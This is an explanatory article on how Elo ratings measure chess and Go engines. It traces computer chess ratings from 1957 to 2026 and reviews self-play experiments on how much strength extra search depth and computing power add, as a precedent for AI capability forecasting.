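# Computer chess and Go ratings as precedents for AI capability trends

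## How Elo ratings measure game-playing programs

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden information, and programmers have used both to test machine intelligence. A program that plays either game is called an engine. Since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, people can rate an engine much as they rate a human player, by having it play many games and calculating its Elo rating from the results. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score between them. Ratings of chess engines go back to 1957, a longer record than exists for any other machine capability.

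People who forecast artificial intelligence use the record of computer chess and Go ratings as a precedent. They study the shape of the improvement, how long it lasted, and how much of it came from faster computers rather than better programs. Interpreting the record reliably requires knowing what an Elo point is and how raters determined the ratings.

### From game results to a number

Arpad Elo devised the system around 1960, and FIDE, the international chess federation, introduced it for human players in 1971. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Write d for a player's rating minus the opponent's. The player's expected score per game is then

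E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two players have equal ratings, the rating difference d is 0 and the expected score E is 0.5. If one player is rated 100 points higher, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so E is 1/1.56, or 0.64, and the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. With a 200-point lead, the stronger player should score about 76. FIDE (2023) uses a printed table instead of the formula, with the same values at those two gaps.

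An expected score counts draws as well as wins, so it differs from the chance of winning. Stefan Pohl keeps a rating list for Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. In one match on the list, Stockfish 18 played 3,000 games against its successor, Stockfish 19 (Pohl, 2026). The older version scored 45.8%, and almost 65% of the games were draws. Under the formula, a score of 45.8% corresponds to a gap of 29 points; Pohl's list has 30. The formula uses only the results of the games, not how they were played. As the computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot told CNRS News, a player can win with poor moves if the opponent's are worse.

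Ratings also have to move when results disagree with them. The standard rule, which appears in the ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae* (the ICU is the Irish Chess Union), is

new rating = old rating + K × (A − E)

where A is the actual score and K sets how far one game can shift a rating. FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players under 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Take K = 20 and the favourite who is 100 points ahead. A win brings 20 × (1 − 0.64) = 7.2 points, a draw costs 2.8 and a loss costs 12.8. If the favourite really does score 64%, gains and losses cancel on average and the rating stays put. If the favourite scores more than that, the rating climbs until the prediction has caught up. The same arithmetic works for Go, although Go players have an older scale of ranks, which they tie to handicap stones (a head start for the weaker side).

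FIDE recalculates its ratings every month because human players get better and worse. A given version of an engine never changes, so the people who keep engine lists can use a statistics program to find the ratings that best fit all their recorded games at once. In *The SSDF Rating List 2020-07-11* (2020), from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, Stockfish 11 scored 76% in 330 games against opponents with an average rating of 3354. A score of 76% corresponds to a lead of 200 points, which suggests a rating of about 3554. The listed rating is 3558, and rounding in the percentage is enough to explain the difference. Even with 330 games, the error margins are +48 and −42 points.

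Games between players of very different strength give the least precise estimates of the rating gap. An opponent rated 600 points lower should score about 3 out of 100, and one rated 700 points lower about 2. Chance can easily outweigh that difference. A player who wins every game has no finite rating, so FIDE assigns a notional lead of 800 points.

### Odds, pools and the missing zero

Dividing the favourite's expected score by the underdog's gives a simpler version of the formula:

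E / (1 − E) = 10^(d/400)

An Elo rating of R corresponds to a strength of 10^(R/400), and two players are expected to share the points from their games in proportion to their strengths. A lead of 400 rating points therefore means odds of 10 to 1. Doubling the odds takes 400 × log₁₀ 2, or about 120, rating points anywhere on the scale.

When an engine's Elo rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. An engine that gained 40 points a year would double those odds every three years. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy treats Elo as the natural measure of chess skill and concludes from the straight line of past ratings that exponential growth in computing produced only linear improvement. That conclusion depends partly on the choice of scale. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) makes the general point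 that progress which slows by one measure always accelerates by some other. A comparison between chess and another skill therefore has to start by checking whether both curves use the same kind of scale.

The odds form also shows that the Elo system assumes rating gaps add up. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C, then A is 400 points above C and should score 91% against C. But the results of A against B and B against C don't guarantee that score, because C's style might trouble A.

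The formula uses only the rating difference d, so adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction. The scale has no natural zero, and FIDE's regulations call it arbitrary. Notes from the University at Buffalo describe a region where everyone's rating is 200 points too low, and explain that these ratings work perfectly well as long as the region stays isolated. Wars and pandemics can cut players off in this way. Ratings in a pool can also drift over the years, since players retire with more points than they brought in. The same notes report that top human ratings were remarkably stable from the late 1970s until sometime between 2011 and 2015, contrary to common complaints of 150 points of inflation.

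The problem is worse in engine lists. CCRL (Computer Chess Rating Lists), a volunteer testing group, publishes separate lists for different variants of chess. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, posted three for variants that shuffle the starting position. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 on one and 3829 on another, but the 264-point gap doesn't measure any gain or loss in its strength. Differences between engines tend to be more consistent across lists, but they can also vary. The engine PlentyChess 8.0.0 is 17 points behind Stockfish 18 on the first list and 20 behind on the second, while Halogen 16 is 198 behind on the first and 121 on the second. Pohl sets his own scale by fixing Stockfish 19 at 3905. He holds that engines have had no realistic ratings on the human scale since they became superhuman, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid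 confusion with human Elo.

People sometimes treat computer and human ratings as if they were on the same scale. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares a rating of 3547 for Stockfish 13, the best program of July 2021, with 2882, the highest rating any human has reached (Magnus Carlsen, in May 2014). With a gap of 665 points, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen should score 1 / (1 + 10^(665/400)), or about 2 points in 100 games. FIDE's table, which uses a curve with a slightly different tail, gives him 1 point in 100 games.

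Thompson and colleagues infer that the best humans have about the same chance against Stockfish as a top amateur has against a grandmaster. This holds only if both ratings are on the same scale, and there is little evidence that they are. Carlsen earned his rating against people, in games for which FIDE requires at least two hours per player at his level. Engines of Stockfish's generation earn theirs against other engines. Humans and engines rarely play each other, and their last major match was in 2006, when a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik. Above that program's level, the only support for Stockfish's rating of 3547 is a series of results between engines, linked by the assumption that rating gaps add up. Stockfish would surely beat Carlsen easily, but the 665-point gap between their ratings is much less certain than such an exact figure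 suggests.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine looks ahead at positions that might arise and evaluates how good they are. Programmers picture the possibilities as a tree, with the current position at the root and a branch for every move. Each position in the tree is a node, and an engine's work is often measured by the number of nodes it examines. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies.

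The engine cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function. This is a rule that turns a position into a number, for instance by counting each side's remaining pieces and the moves available to them. The engine then works backwards to the current position, assuming that it will choose the move with the highest value on each of its own turns and that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the engine. It plays the move that leads to the highest value under these assumptions.

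An engine can choose a bad move because the danger lies just beyond the depth where its search stopped, or because its evaluation misjudges a position. More computing power helps with both, but the number of positions grows rapidly with depth. Thompson and colleagues give a simplified case with 10 possible moves at each turn, where searching four plies leads to 10,000 positions and six plies to 1,000,000. In real chess there are 400 possible positions after one move by each side. An engine can save effort by discarding unpromising moves early, but this requires more work on each position.

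The first chess algorithm, Alan Turing's, existed only on paper, and working it by hand took 15 to 30 minutes per move to look two moves ahead. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer of the 1990s, examined 200 million positions a second. Pohl measured Stockfish 19 at about 500,000 nodes a second on one processor thread, with 31 games running on the machine at once. Such counts are useful for comparing a program with itself on different hardware. They mean little between different programs because some engines do far more work on each node. AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017, for example, puts heavy emphasis on careful evaluation.

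### Who plays the games

For the first decades of computer chess, the only rated opponents were people. MacHack IV, the first program to enter a tournament, finished with one draw and four losses. That 10% score puts a player about 380 points below the opposition, but a draw in one of the lost games would have reduced the gap to 240. Ratings from this period can easily be off by a hundred points or more because they are based on so few games. Even the most famous result is a small sample. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* recounts that Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. That score implies Deep Blue was 58 points stronger, but if Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, it would imply Deep Blue was 58 points weaker.

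Rating lists overcame the shortage of games by having engines play one another. The oldest important list belongs to the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which began in 1984 and at first tested dedicated chess computers with built-in boards. Its games run at a human tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020). *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 "computers", each a program on a particular machine, so the engine Arasan 23.4 has two entries, 3524 on an eight-core Ryzen processor and 3439 on an older Q6600. Engines on the list mostly use their own opening books (stored sequences of first moves), and on the newest hardware they also calculate during the opponent's turn.

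An SSDF rating measures a program together with the computer it runs on, so it can change even when no program has changed. In 2008 the association switched to machines with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system, and Grace reports that ratings rose by 120 points on average.

CCRL, which started in 2005, tries to keep the hardware constant. Its main list uses a pace of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K. Volunteers with other machines run a benchmark and adjust the clock. Under the group's original standard of 40 moves in 40 minutes, a tester whose computer was 15% slower than the reference had to allow 46 minutes. The adjustment lets a single-processor engine search a similar number of nodes whoever runs the test. CCRL's published conditions also ban the engines' own opening books, learning between games and thinking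 on the opponent's time. Testers normally play 30 games per pair of engines and avoid pairings more than 400 points apart. The resulting ratings come much closer to measuring the program alone, though an engine that can use several processors still gains rating points from doing so. The group's blitz list, at 2 minutes plus 1 second a move, drew on 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs when CCRL (2026) computed it in May.

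The Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also from 2005, is similar. A tester in the forum thread *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) names three current lists: 40 moves in 4 minutes, 40 moves in 20 minutes, and 5 minutes plus 3 seconds a move, where engines may think during the opponent's turn. The 20-minute list already contained 361,408 games when Schüle (2009), in *CEGT*, announced that week's additions. Even with a large sample, however, changes in method can shift a list's ratings. At the start of 2012, the ratings of all the top engines on CEGT's 4-minute list dropped together by around 200 points. The programs of 2011 still existed and had not become worse, so Grace attributes the drop to a change of method.

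Engine championships are the remaining source. The World Computer Chess Championship dates from 1974, and it has far fewer games than a rating list. For most of its history entrants could use any hardware, so its results depend on both the quality of the program and the size of the machine. To get one series from 1957 to 2019, Thompson and colleagues had to join ratings from games against humans, which they used up to 2006, with ratings from the championship, where engines play only each other.

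## Chess ratings from 1957 to the present

Most histories of computer chess ratings begin with a program that Alex Bernstein and colleagues wrote at IBM around 1957. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates it at about 800, the level of a human beginner. That rating is uncertain because it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could find no source behind it. Another chart, by L. Stephen Coles in the magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, shows a machine rated above 1000 around 1950, several years before any computer ran a complete chess program. The first rating has little effect on the long-run slope, since an error of 200 points in 1957 changes the average gain over forty years by only 5 points a year.

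MacHack, from MIT, did badly in its first tournament in 1967 but was rated around 1500 by the end of the decade, about the level of an average tournament player. By 1980 the best programs were near 2000, according to Grace. In 1983 Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs with special circuits for generating moves, passed 2200, the American threshold for a master. Five years later Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, was playing at about 2550, or grandmaster level. IBM hired the core of that team, and their next machine was Deep Blue.

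Deep Blue played two matches against Garry Kasparov. It won the first game in Philadelphia in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. IBM upgraded it heavily for the rematch in New York in May 1997, which Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Kasparov suggested that human players had intervened on the machine's behalf during the second game of the rematch. IBM retired Deep Blue afterwards, so it never played enough games to earn a proper rating. Kasparov's rating, around 2800, is only a rough guide to its strength.

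These machines were one-offs or ran on very large computers. The SSDF list mostly covered what a hobbyist could buy, and its top rating lagged theirs by seven to eleven years. It passed Belle's 2200 in 1993 and Deep Thought's 2550 in 1999, and reached 2800 in 2004. The scales don't match exactly, but the mismatch is too small to explain the lag.

The choice of machine also changes the slope. Ratings rose 50 points a year over the forty years from Bernstein's program, at 800, to Deep Blue, at about 2800. The rise is only 40 points a year if the endpoint is HIARCS 6.0, which led the SSDF list in 1997 with 2418 on a Pentium processor.

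### The SSDF list, decade by decade

The SSDF's year-end top ratings are the longest series from a single testing group. Each gain below is the top rating at the end of the period minus the top rating at the start.

| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 1631 | 2138 | 85 |
| 1990–2000 | 2138 | 2607 | 47 |
| 2000–2010 | 2607 | 3227 | 62 |
| 2010–2020 | 3227 | 3573 | 35 |
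| 2020–2023 | 3573 | 3586 | 4 |

Single years distort the figures for the 1980s and the 2000s. In 1985 the top rating rose by 196 points, when the Mephisto Amsterdam replaced another dedicated chess computer. From the end of that year, the gain averaged 62 points a year for the rest of the 1980s. In 2008 the top rating rose by 303 points. From 2000 to 2007 the gain averaged 47 points a year, the same as in the 1990s.

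The smooth part of the series therefore runs from 1985 to 2007, and Grace reports a gain of about 50 points a year for that period. Coles calculated a lower rate in 1994, roughly 40 points a year since 1960, and Thompson, Ge and Manso get 37.6 from their joined series of human games and championships. These estimates cover different years and different kinds of machine, so they don't really contradict one another. The choice of rate still affects extrapolations, because a gain of 500 points takes about ten years at Grace's rate and more than thirteen at Thompson, Ge and Manso's.

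Over shorter periods, the trend looks more like a series of steps than a steady line. SSDF (2019) lists the computers it used from the Pentium era onwards: a 200 MHz Pentium, a 450 MHz K6-2, a 1200 MHz Athlon, a four-core Intel Q6600 and an eight-core Ryzen 1800X. The list's leader moved to a newer one of these computers in 1999, 2001, 2008 and 2017. The leaders gained 988 points between 1997 and 2017, and 579 of them, almost three-fifths, came in those four years. New programs also took the lead in those years, so these figures don't isolate the hardware's contribution. They do show that the long-run trend looks steady partly because it averages over jumps that came when the testers chose to change computers.

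The 2017 step was messy because Komodo 11.01, which took the lead at 3406, ran on the new Ryzen machine while all its opponents ran on the older Q6600. A poster in the forum thread *In case you missed it* complained that two earlier Komodos, a "prehistoric" Rybka and several other dated engines were no basis for a rating. By the end of 2018 Stockfish 9 had 3502, a rise of 136 points in two years. The new computer could account for between under a quarter and nearly three-quarters of that rise. On the SSDF's last list, Chiron 5.01 is 30 points stronger on the Ryzen than on the Q6600, and Arasan 23.4 is 79 points stronger. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) gives a difference of just under 100 points for Marvin 5.1.0.

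### The jump of 2008

Rybka 2.3.1 was the top-rated program at the end of 2007, with a rating of 2935. A year later a newer version, Deep Rybka 3, led with 3238. AI Impacts tested the series for discontinuities as part of a wider study of sudden progress in technology. Assuming a linear trend, it found no discontinuity of ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. It estimated the 2008 jump at four years of progress at the trend rate, which was below the ten-year threshold but notable in such a regular series.

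The four-year discontinuity can be reproduced by fitting a straight line to the leaders' ratings from 1984 to 2007. The line rises by 53 points a year and gives about 3026 for 2008. Deep Rybka 3 was 212 points above that, which is four years of progress. The raw rise from 2007 was larger, at 303 points or about six years of progress, because it includes one year's expected growth and the 2007 leader was a little below the line. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a program 530 points above the line. Under the Elo formula, such a program would be expected to score about 95% against an opponent on the line.

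Even four years is too much to credit to the program. Grace found that the SSDF introduced the Q6600 just as Rybka 3 replaced its predecessor, so its list combines the effects of new hardware and a new program. She compared it with CCRL and CEGT, which hadn't changed their hardware. Both lists also show a large jump at around the same time, so Rybka 3 was much stronger than its predecessor. The SSDF's jump was roughly 120 points bigger than theirs, which matches the average gain of programs on its list when the new computers arrived. That leaves about 180 points for Rybka itself.

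Taking 120 points off Deep Rybka 3's rating puts it about 90 points above the fitted line, or less than two years ahead. This correction is probably too large, because earlier hardware upgrades helped to produce the line. A fair estimate of the software's share of the discontinuity is two to four years.

After the jump, the top rating stayed nearly flat, slipping from 3238 in 2008 to 3221 in 2012. Grace says this decline makes little sense as a record of the best ability available, since the older programs still existed. The SSDF's leader was also not necessarily the best program in the world. Writing in 2013, Grace calls Houdini the top-rated engine, yet Houdini never appears among the SSDF's year-end leaders. Some of the flatness may therefore come from which programs the association tested. CCRL's record for 2006 to 2013 is also uneven. Its two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008, both came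 with new versions of Rybka, while twelve other changes of program are much harder to see.

### Where the series stops

The SSDF stopped publishing its rating list at the end of 2023. The final list, *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023), covers 164,540 games by 440 computers. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) 0.29.0 is first with a rating of 3586, and Stockfish 16 is second with 3582. Leela is an open-source engine whose neural network learned from self-play, as AlphaZero's did. Its 3586 rating dates from December 2023, though it is sometimes misdated to late 2024. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) uses the same list, and a copy archived in July 2026 still ends in 2023.

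The earlier figure of 3558 for Stockfish 11 was correct in July 2020, but after another 120 games the same version is rated 3529 on the final list. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* shows Leela 0.29.0 entering at 3610, the first program above 3600, but it had lost 24 points by December. Stockfish 10 and Stockfish 12, the leaders at the end of 2019 and 2020, each lost a little over 25 points.

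A likely reason is selection. When several programs have similar ratings, the leader has often had some luck, and its rating tends to fall as it plays more games. A series of each year's top rating will therefore be slightly too high. If the excess stays near 25 points, it has little effect on a slope measured over decades, but it is nearly twice the 13 points gained between 2020 and 2023. Copying errors are smaller. One widely used table gives 3581 for the end of 2022, while *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) gives 3575.

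Only 30 points separate the top ten entries on the final list, and each rating has an error margin of between 25 and 50 points in either direction. The SSDF also ran the top two on different hardware, Leela on a graphics card and Stockfish on the Ryzen. Comparing Stockfish versions on the same computer avoids that problem. Stockfish 16 is 80 points above Stockfish 10 and was released about four and a half years later, a gain of 17 or 18 points a year. This is well below the old rate, though games between engines this strong may understate the improvement.

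Other groups have continued testing, but each list has its own scale, so their ratings can't be appended to the SSDF series. In July 2026, Stockfish 18 led one of CCRL's lists, 6 points ahead of the engine Reckless. The world championship, which supplied Thompson, Ge and Manso with their later data, can't extend the record either. *2024 world computer chess championships* announced that the October 2024 event would be the last, after fifty years.

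### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts estimates that computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human. The estimate runs from Bernstein's program in 1957 to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the SSDF list. That rating was higher than the human record at the time, Kasparov's 2851, and is also higher than the present one, Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

The 2006 end date could be off by several years. The SSDF calibrated its scale in 2000 with games against humans, so a comparison in 2006 is better founded than one with today's engines. But if its ratings were 100 points too low, the top program passed Kasparov in 2002, and if they were 100 points too high, it passed him only in 2008. The crossing took forty years if the end point is Deep Blue's match, which shows when the strongest machine could first beat the champion. The 2006 date is closer to when anyone with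 a good desktop program could.

Programs spent most of those years in the upper part of the rating range. They played at beginner level from the start and reached the level of an average tournament player in only about ten years. They didn't reach a master's rating of 2200 until 1983, and Deep Blue's win came fourteen years after that.

The ratings show no change of pace when programs reached the human level. The top SSDF rating rose by 51 points a year from 1985 to 2006 and by 40 a year from 2006 to 2023, even with the flat years at the end. Human ratings hardly moved over the same period. Carlsen was still first in June 2026, with 2841, according to *Arjun Returns To Top 10 In June Rating List* (2026).

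### Forecasts of a computer champion

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. The best program was rated about 800 and a world champion about 2700, so the prediction required a gain of 190 points a year, roughly four times what programs went on to achieve. Simon and Newell had no trend to go by. At the rates measured later, a program rated 800 in 1957 would reach Kasparov's 2851 in 1998 (at 50 points a year) or 2008 (at 40).

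In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish master, bet several AI researchers, including John McCarthy, that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. His rating was around 2300 and MacHack's was around 1500. At 40 or 50 points a year, programs would close only 400 or 500 points of that 800-point gap in ten years, so the bet was a good one. In 1978 Levy beat Chess 4.7, from Northwestern University, by 3½ to 1½. That score corresponds to a lead of 147 points, which suggests that programs had gained on him faster than the long-run average, although five games are little evidence. He beat Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984. He lost 4–0 to Deep Thought in 1989, one year after programs would have caught him if they had gained 40 points a year since 1968.

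Ken Thompson's work on Belle offered a way to forecast ratings from search depth. In the 1970s he had versions of Belle that differed only in speed play one another, and Grace reports that each extra ply added about 200 points between 1400 and 2000. If that trend had continued from a rating of 2000 at seven plies, a machine would have needed eleven or twelve plies to match Kasparov's best rating. Levy and the computer scientist Monty Newborn estimated that each extra ply takes about six times the speed, so matching Kasparov would have required a machine about 2,000 times faster than the one searching seven plies.

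Deep Blue searched to roughly twelve plies, and further in forcing lines, which makes this extrapolation look excellent, though its accuracy may have been partly luck. Thompson had already found that the gain per ply shrank above 2000, which would have raised the required depth, but Deep Blue's evaluation was far richer than Belle's, which would have lowered it.

Deep Blue's designers made a similar calculation. In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, they described a machine that would examine a billion positions a second, more than a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. A thousandfold increase in speed lets a program search about four plies deeper, which adds 800 points at 200 points per ply. They expected a rating of about 3400 if the relation between speed and strength held, and thought the machine might beat the world champion as early as 1992.

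Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, came five years later, in 1997, and examined 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. At that speed, the designers' rule predicted a rating of about 3220 and a score of around 5½ out of 6 against Kasparov, but Deep Blue scored 3½. Six games is a small sample, but luck alone does not easily explain the shortfall. The most obvious possible explanation is that searching deeper brought diminishing returns.

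The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from ratings alone. By his own later account, he noted in 1989 that computers were gaining about 45 points a year while the best humans were not improving, and he projected that computers would overtake them in 1998, which was off by one year. His projection also depended on starting from the strongest machines of the day. The top computer on the SSDF list at the end of 1989 was rated 2027, and at 45 points a year it would not have reached Kasparov's level until 2007.

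## How much strength extra computing buys in chess

Deep Blue's designers expected each extra ply of search to add 200 rating points, but their machine fell short of that. The historical ratings can't show why, because programs and computers improved together. An experimenter can separate the two effects by having an engine play a copy of itself that gets more time, nodes or depth. Both copies have the same chess knowledge, so any rating gap between them comes from computing power.

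### From computing power to depth

Suppose every position offers b possible moves, a number known as the branching factor. A search of d plies then ends in b^d positions, so an engine that can examine N positions reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

Searching one ply (a move by one side) deeper multiplies the computation by b, the number of moves the engine examines in each position. Doubling the computing power therefore adds log 2 / log b plies, however deep the engine already searches. A middlegame position has roughly 36 legal moves, so an engine that examined all of them would need 36 times the computing power to search one ply deeper, and a doubling would add only about a fifth of a ply.

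Engines do better than this with alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions that cannot affect the choice of move. Say an engine playing White has three moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions. The engine examines A first and finds that Black's best reply leaves the game level, at 0. It then turns to B, where Black's first reply wins a knight, at −3. The engine skips Black's other two replies to B, because B is already worth −3 or less to White and A is better. If the first reply to C is also bad for White, the engine examines 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions instead of 9 and still picks the same move as a full search.

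The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines moves. If it had tried White's worst move first, it would have skipped less or nothing. If the engine always tries the best move first and d is even, it examines 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions instead of b^d. With 36 moves and four plies, that means 2,591 positions instead of 1,679,616. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by about √36, or 6, which is also Levy and Newborn's estimate for real programs, so doubling the computing adds about 0.4 plies. Engines get close to the best order by searching to one ply, then two, then three, each time starting with the moves that looked best in the previous search.

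Modern engines also cut short lines that look unpromising, at some risk of missing a good move. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish project test results, gives node counts for single searches from the starting position. To reach depth 49, Stockfish 10 needed 121 billion nodes and Stockfish 17 needed 357 million, 338 times fewer. The effective branching factor is the number that, raised to the power of the depth, gives the node count. It is about 1.68 for Stockfish 10 and 1.49 for Stockfish 17.

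Stockfish skips many lines of play, so a search to depth 49 does not examine everything 49 plies ahead. In rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a page by the engine author Ed Schröder, the old-fashioned engine ProDeo scored 92% against Stockfish 8 when both searched to depth 4, because Stockfish's shallow searches examine less than ProDeo's. Stockfish pulled ahead only at depth 10. A ply is therefore a poor unit for comparing programs, and most later experiments count doublings of computing instead.

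### Points per ply

Ken Thompson pioneered these self-play tests with Belle. In his experiment published in 1982, each version of Belle searching 3 to 8 plies played 20 games against the version searching one ply deeper, and each extra ply added 246 rating points on average. In 1983, he and Joe Condon played all the versions from 4 to 9 plies against each other, again in 20-game matches, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. In the later results, the gains seemed to shrink from about six plies onwards. If each extra ply takes six times as much computing, the two averages correspond to 95 and 84 points per doubling of computing.

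Twenty games are too few to measure such gaps. Belle at five plies beat Belle at four by 14½ to 5½, a score of 72.5% and a gap of 168 points. Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, gives the standard error of a score w over n games as

s = √(w(1 − w) / n)

For this match s is 0.10, so a range of 1.96 standard errors either way runs from 53% to 92%, and the true gap could be from 20 to 430 points. The formula ignores draws, which makes the range somewhat too wide, but the conclusion hardly changes. Heinz reviewed seven published self-play experiments, judged that none had enough games per match to measure the gains reliably, and recommended at least 1,000. Four other programs had shown gains of 195 to 232 points per ply, in matches of 16 to 80 games.

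One of those experiments compared the chess machine Hitech with Lotech, the same machine with less chess knowledge. Lotech gained 232 rating points per extra ply of search and Hitech gained 195. This is consistent with search helping more when a program has less chess knowledge, but each match had only 16 games, so the difference could easily be chance.

None of these studies found a clear decline in the gain per ply, although almost everyone in the field expected one. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) notes that a program searching one ply deeper than its opponent kept scoring about 80% as depth increased, whereas in Othello and checkers the benefit shrank. The paper argues that returns diminish in chess too, but that programs make so many errors at depths up to nine plies that they hide the effect. *Search Versus Knowledge in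 Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) also calls the apparently linear gain misleading.

Heinz doubted that their evidence would survive a strict statistical test, so he ran a much larger experiment. He had Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial engines of the time, play 14,650 games at depths from 5 to 12 plies, with 1,050 to 3,000 games per match. The sixth ply added 159 rating points and the seventh added 169. After that the gain fell with every ply, to 84 points for the twelfth. The error margins are small enough to establish the decline with 95% confidence, though not its exact shape.

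Deep Blue searched roughly twelve plies deep. If it gained as much from extra depth as Fritz did, its last plies added about half as much strength as its designers had assumed. Fritz was a different program, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports diminishing returns as an explanation for Deep Blue's shortfall.

Another way to study depth is to record how often one more ply changes the engine's chosen move. Heinz describes a test in which Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the engine Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply on, Crafty changed its move in 15% to 17% of positions, and the rate hardly declined with depth. Heinz's own engine, DarkThought, still changed its move in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. Together with the Fritz games, this suggests that an extra ply changes the move about as often in deeper searches, but that the changes matter less.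 Guid and Bratko (2007) studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with three engines. The pattern of diminishing returns varied with how good the position was and with the quality of the engine's evaluation function, so there may be no single rate for chess as a whole.

### Points per doubling

The most useful series of matches for a single engine comes from TalkChess, a computer-chess forum. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos had two copies of Houdini 3 play each other, giving one twice as many nodes per move. He began with 4,000 nodes against 2,000 and went on for 13 doublings. The early matches had about 5,000 games each, and the last four had about 1,000 each.

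Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, tested Stockfish 8 with progressively less thinking time. On CCRL's reference hardware at 40 moves in 15 minutes, Stockfish 8 examined about 17.5 million nodes per move and had a rating of 3302. Hippke's own computer was faster and matched that node count with 90 seconds for 40 moves. He played this version against one with 45 seconds, then kept halving the time.

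| Nodes per move before doubling (approximate) | Gain for Houdini 3 | Gain for Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 303 | – |
| 4,000 | 280 | 335 |
| 8,000 | 237 | 201 |
| 16,000 | 208 | 277 |
| 32,000 | 179 | 86 |
| 64,000 | 156 | 175 |
| 128,000 | 136 | 53 |
| 256,000 | 134 | 67 |
| 512,000 | 115 | 108 |
| 1 million | 93 | 35 |
| 2 million | 79 | 28 |
| 4 million | 78 | 20 |
| 8 million | 68 | 14 |

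Both engines gain far less from a doubling at the bottom of the table than at the top. The figure of 60 or 70 points per doubling often quoted on forums therefore applies to only part of the curve.

The individual Stockfish figures are imprecise. Hippke measured the 14-point lead, which corresponds to an expected score of 52%, over 100 games. If 60% of those games were draws, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points of score, or 43 Elo points. The copy with twice the time could therefore have been anywhere from 29 points weaker to 57 points stronger. Reducing the margin to 14 points would take about 950 games. According to Stockfish's FAQ, measuring differences accurately at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games.

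The last four Stockfish steps average 24 points. If each step had 100 games, pooling them gives a margin of error of about 22 points on that average, so chance alone doesn't explain why these gains are so far below Houdini's.

Hippke's set-up might explain his small gains at high node counts. *Useful data* includes a 1,000-game test in which an older version of Stockfish had eight times as long as its opponent (480 seconds plus 4.8 per move, against 60 plus 0.6). It finished 218 points ahead, with a margin of error of 16, which is 73 points per doubling. At around a million nodes a second, that test covers roughly the range from one or two million nodes per move upwards, where three of Hippke's doublings add at most 83 points in all. Schröder's Stockfish 9 also gained more than Hippke's figures suggest. It gained 83 points when he doubled the time for 40 moves from one minute to two, and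 45 to 52 points at the slowest time controls he tried. One possible reason for Hippke's lower figures is that the command he published doesn't load any set of opening positions. If every game began from the normal starting position, the copies may have played many similar games and drawn too often. The upper end of Hippke's series is probably too low, and Houdini's figures are a better guide to the shape of the curve.

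The 13 Houdini gains sum to 2,066 points, but the actual gap between the strongest and weakest copies may be different, since nobody played them against each other. Uri Blass, another forum member, guessed that a direct match between n and 4n nodes would show a smaller gap than two separate doublings added together. Laskos guessed that it would show a slightly larger one. Schröder's results support Blass's guess. Three successive doublings of Stockfish 9's time, starting from 40 moves in 15 seconds, added 109, 94 and 83 points, or 286 in total, while a direct match between the starting time and eight times as much gave 253. Chance could just about explain the difference, but he found a similar one when starting from 30 seconds, with 243 points in total against 215 in the direct match.

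### Newer versions of Stockfish

In another thread, *Diminishing returns of increasing search depth*, Laskos forecast that doubling the thinking time, then worth around 70 points, would be worth 50 by 2017. Schröder's 2018 figures for slow games are close to 50, although each comes from only 100 or 200 games.

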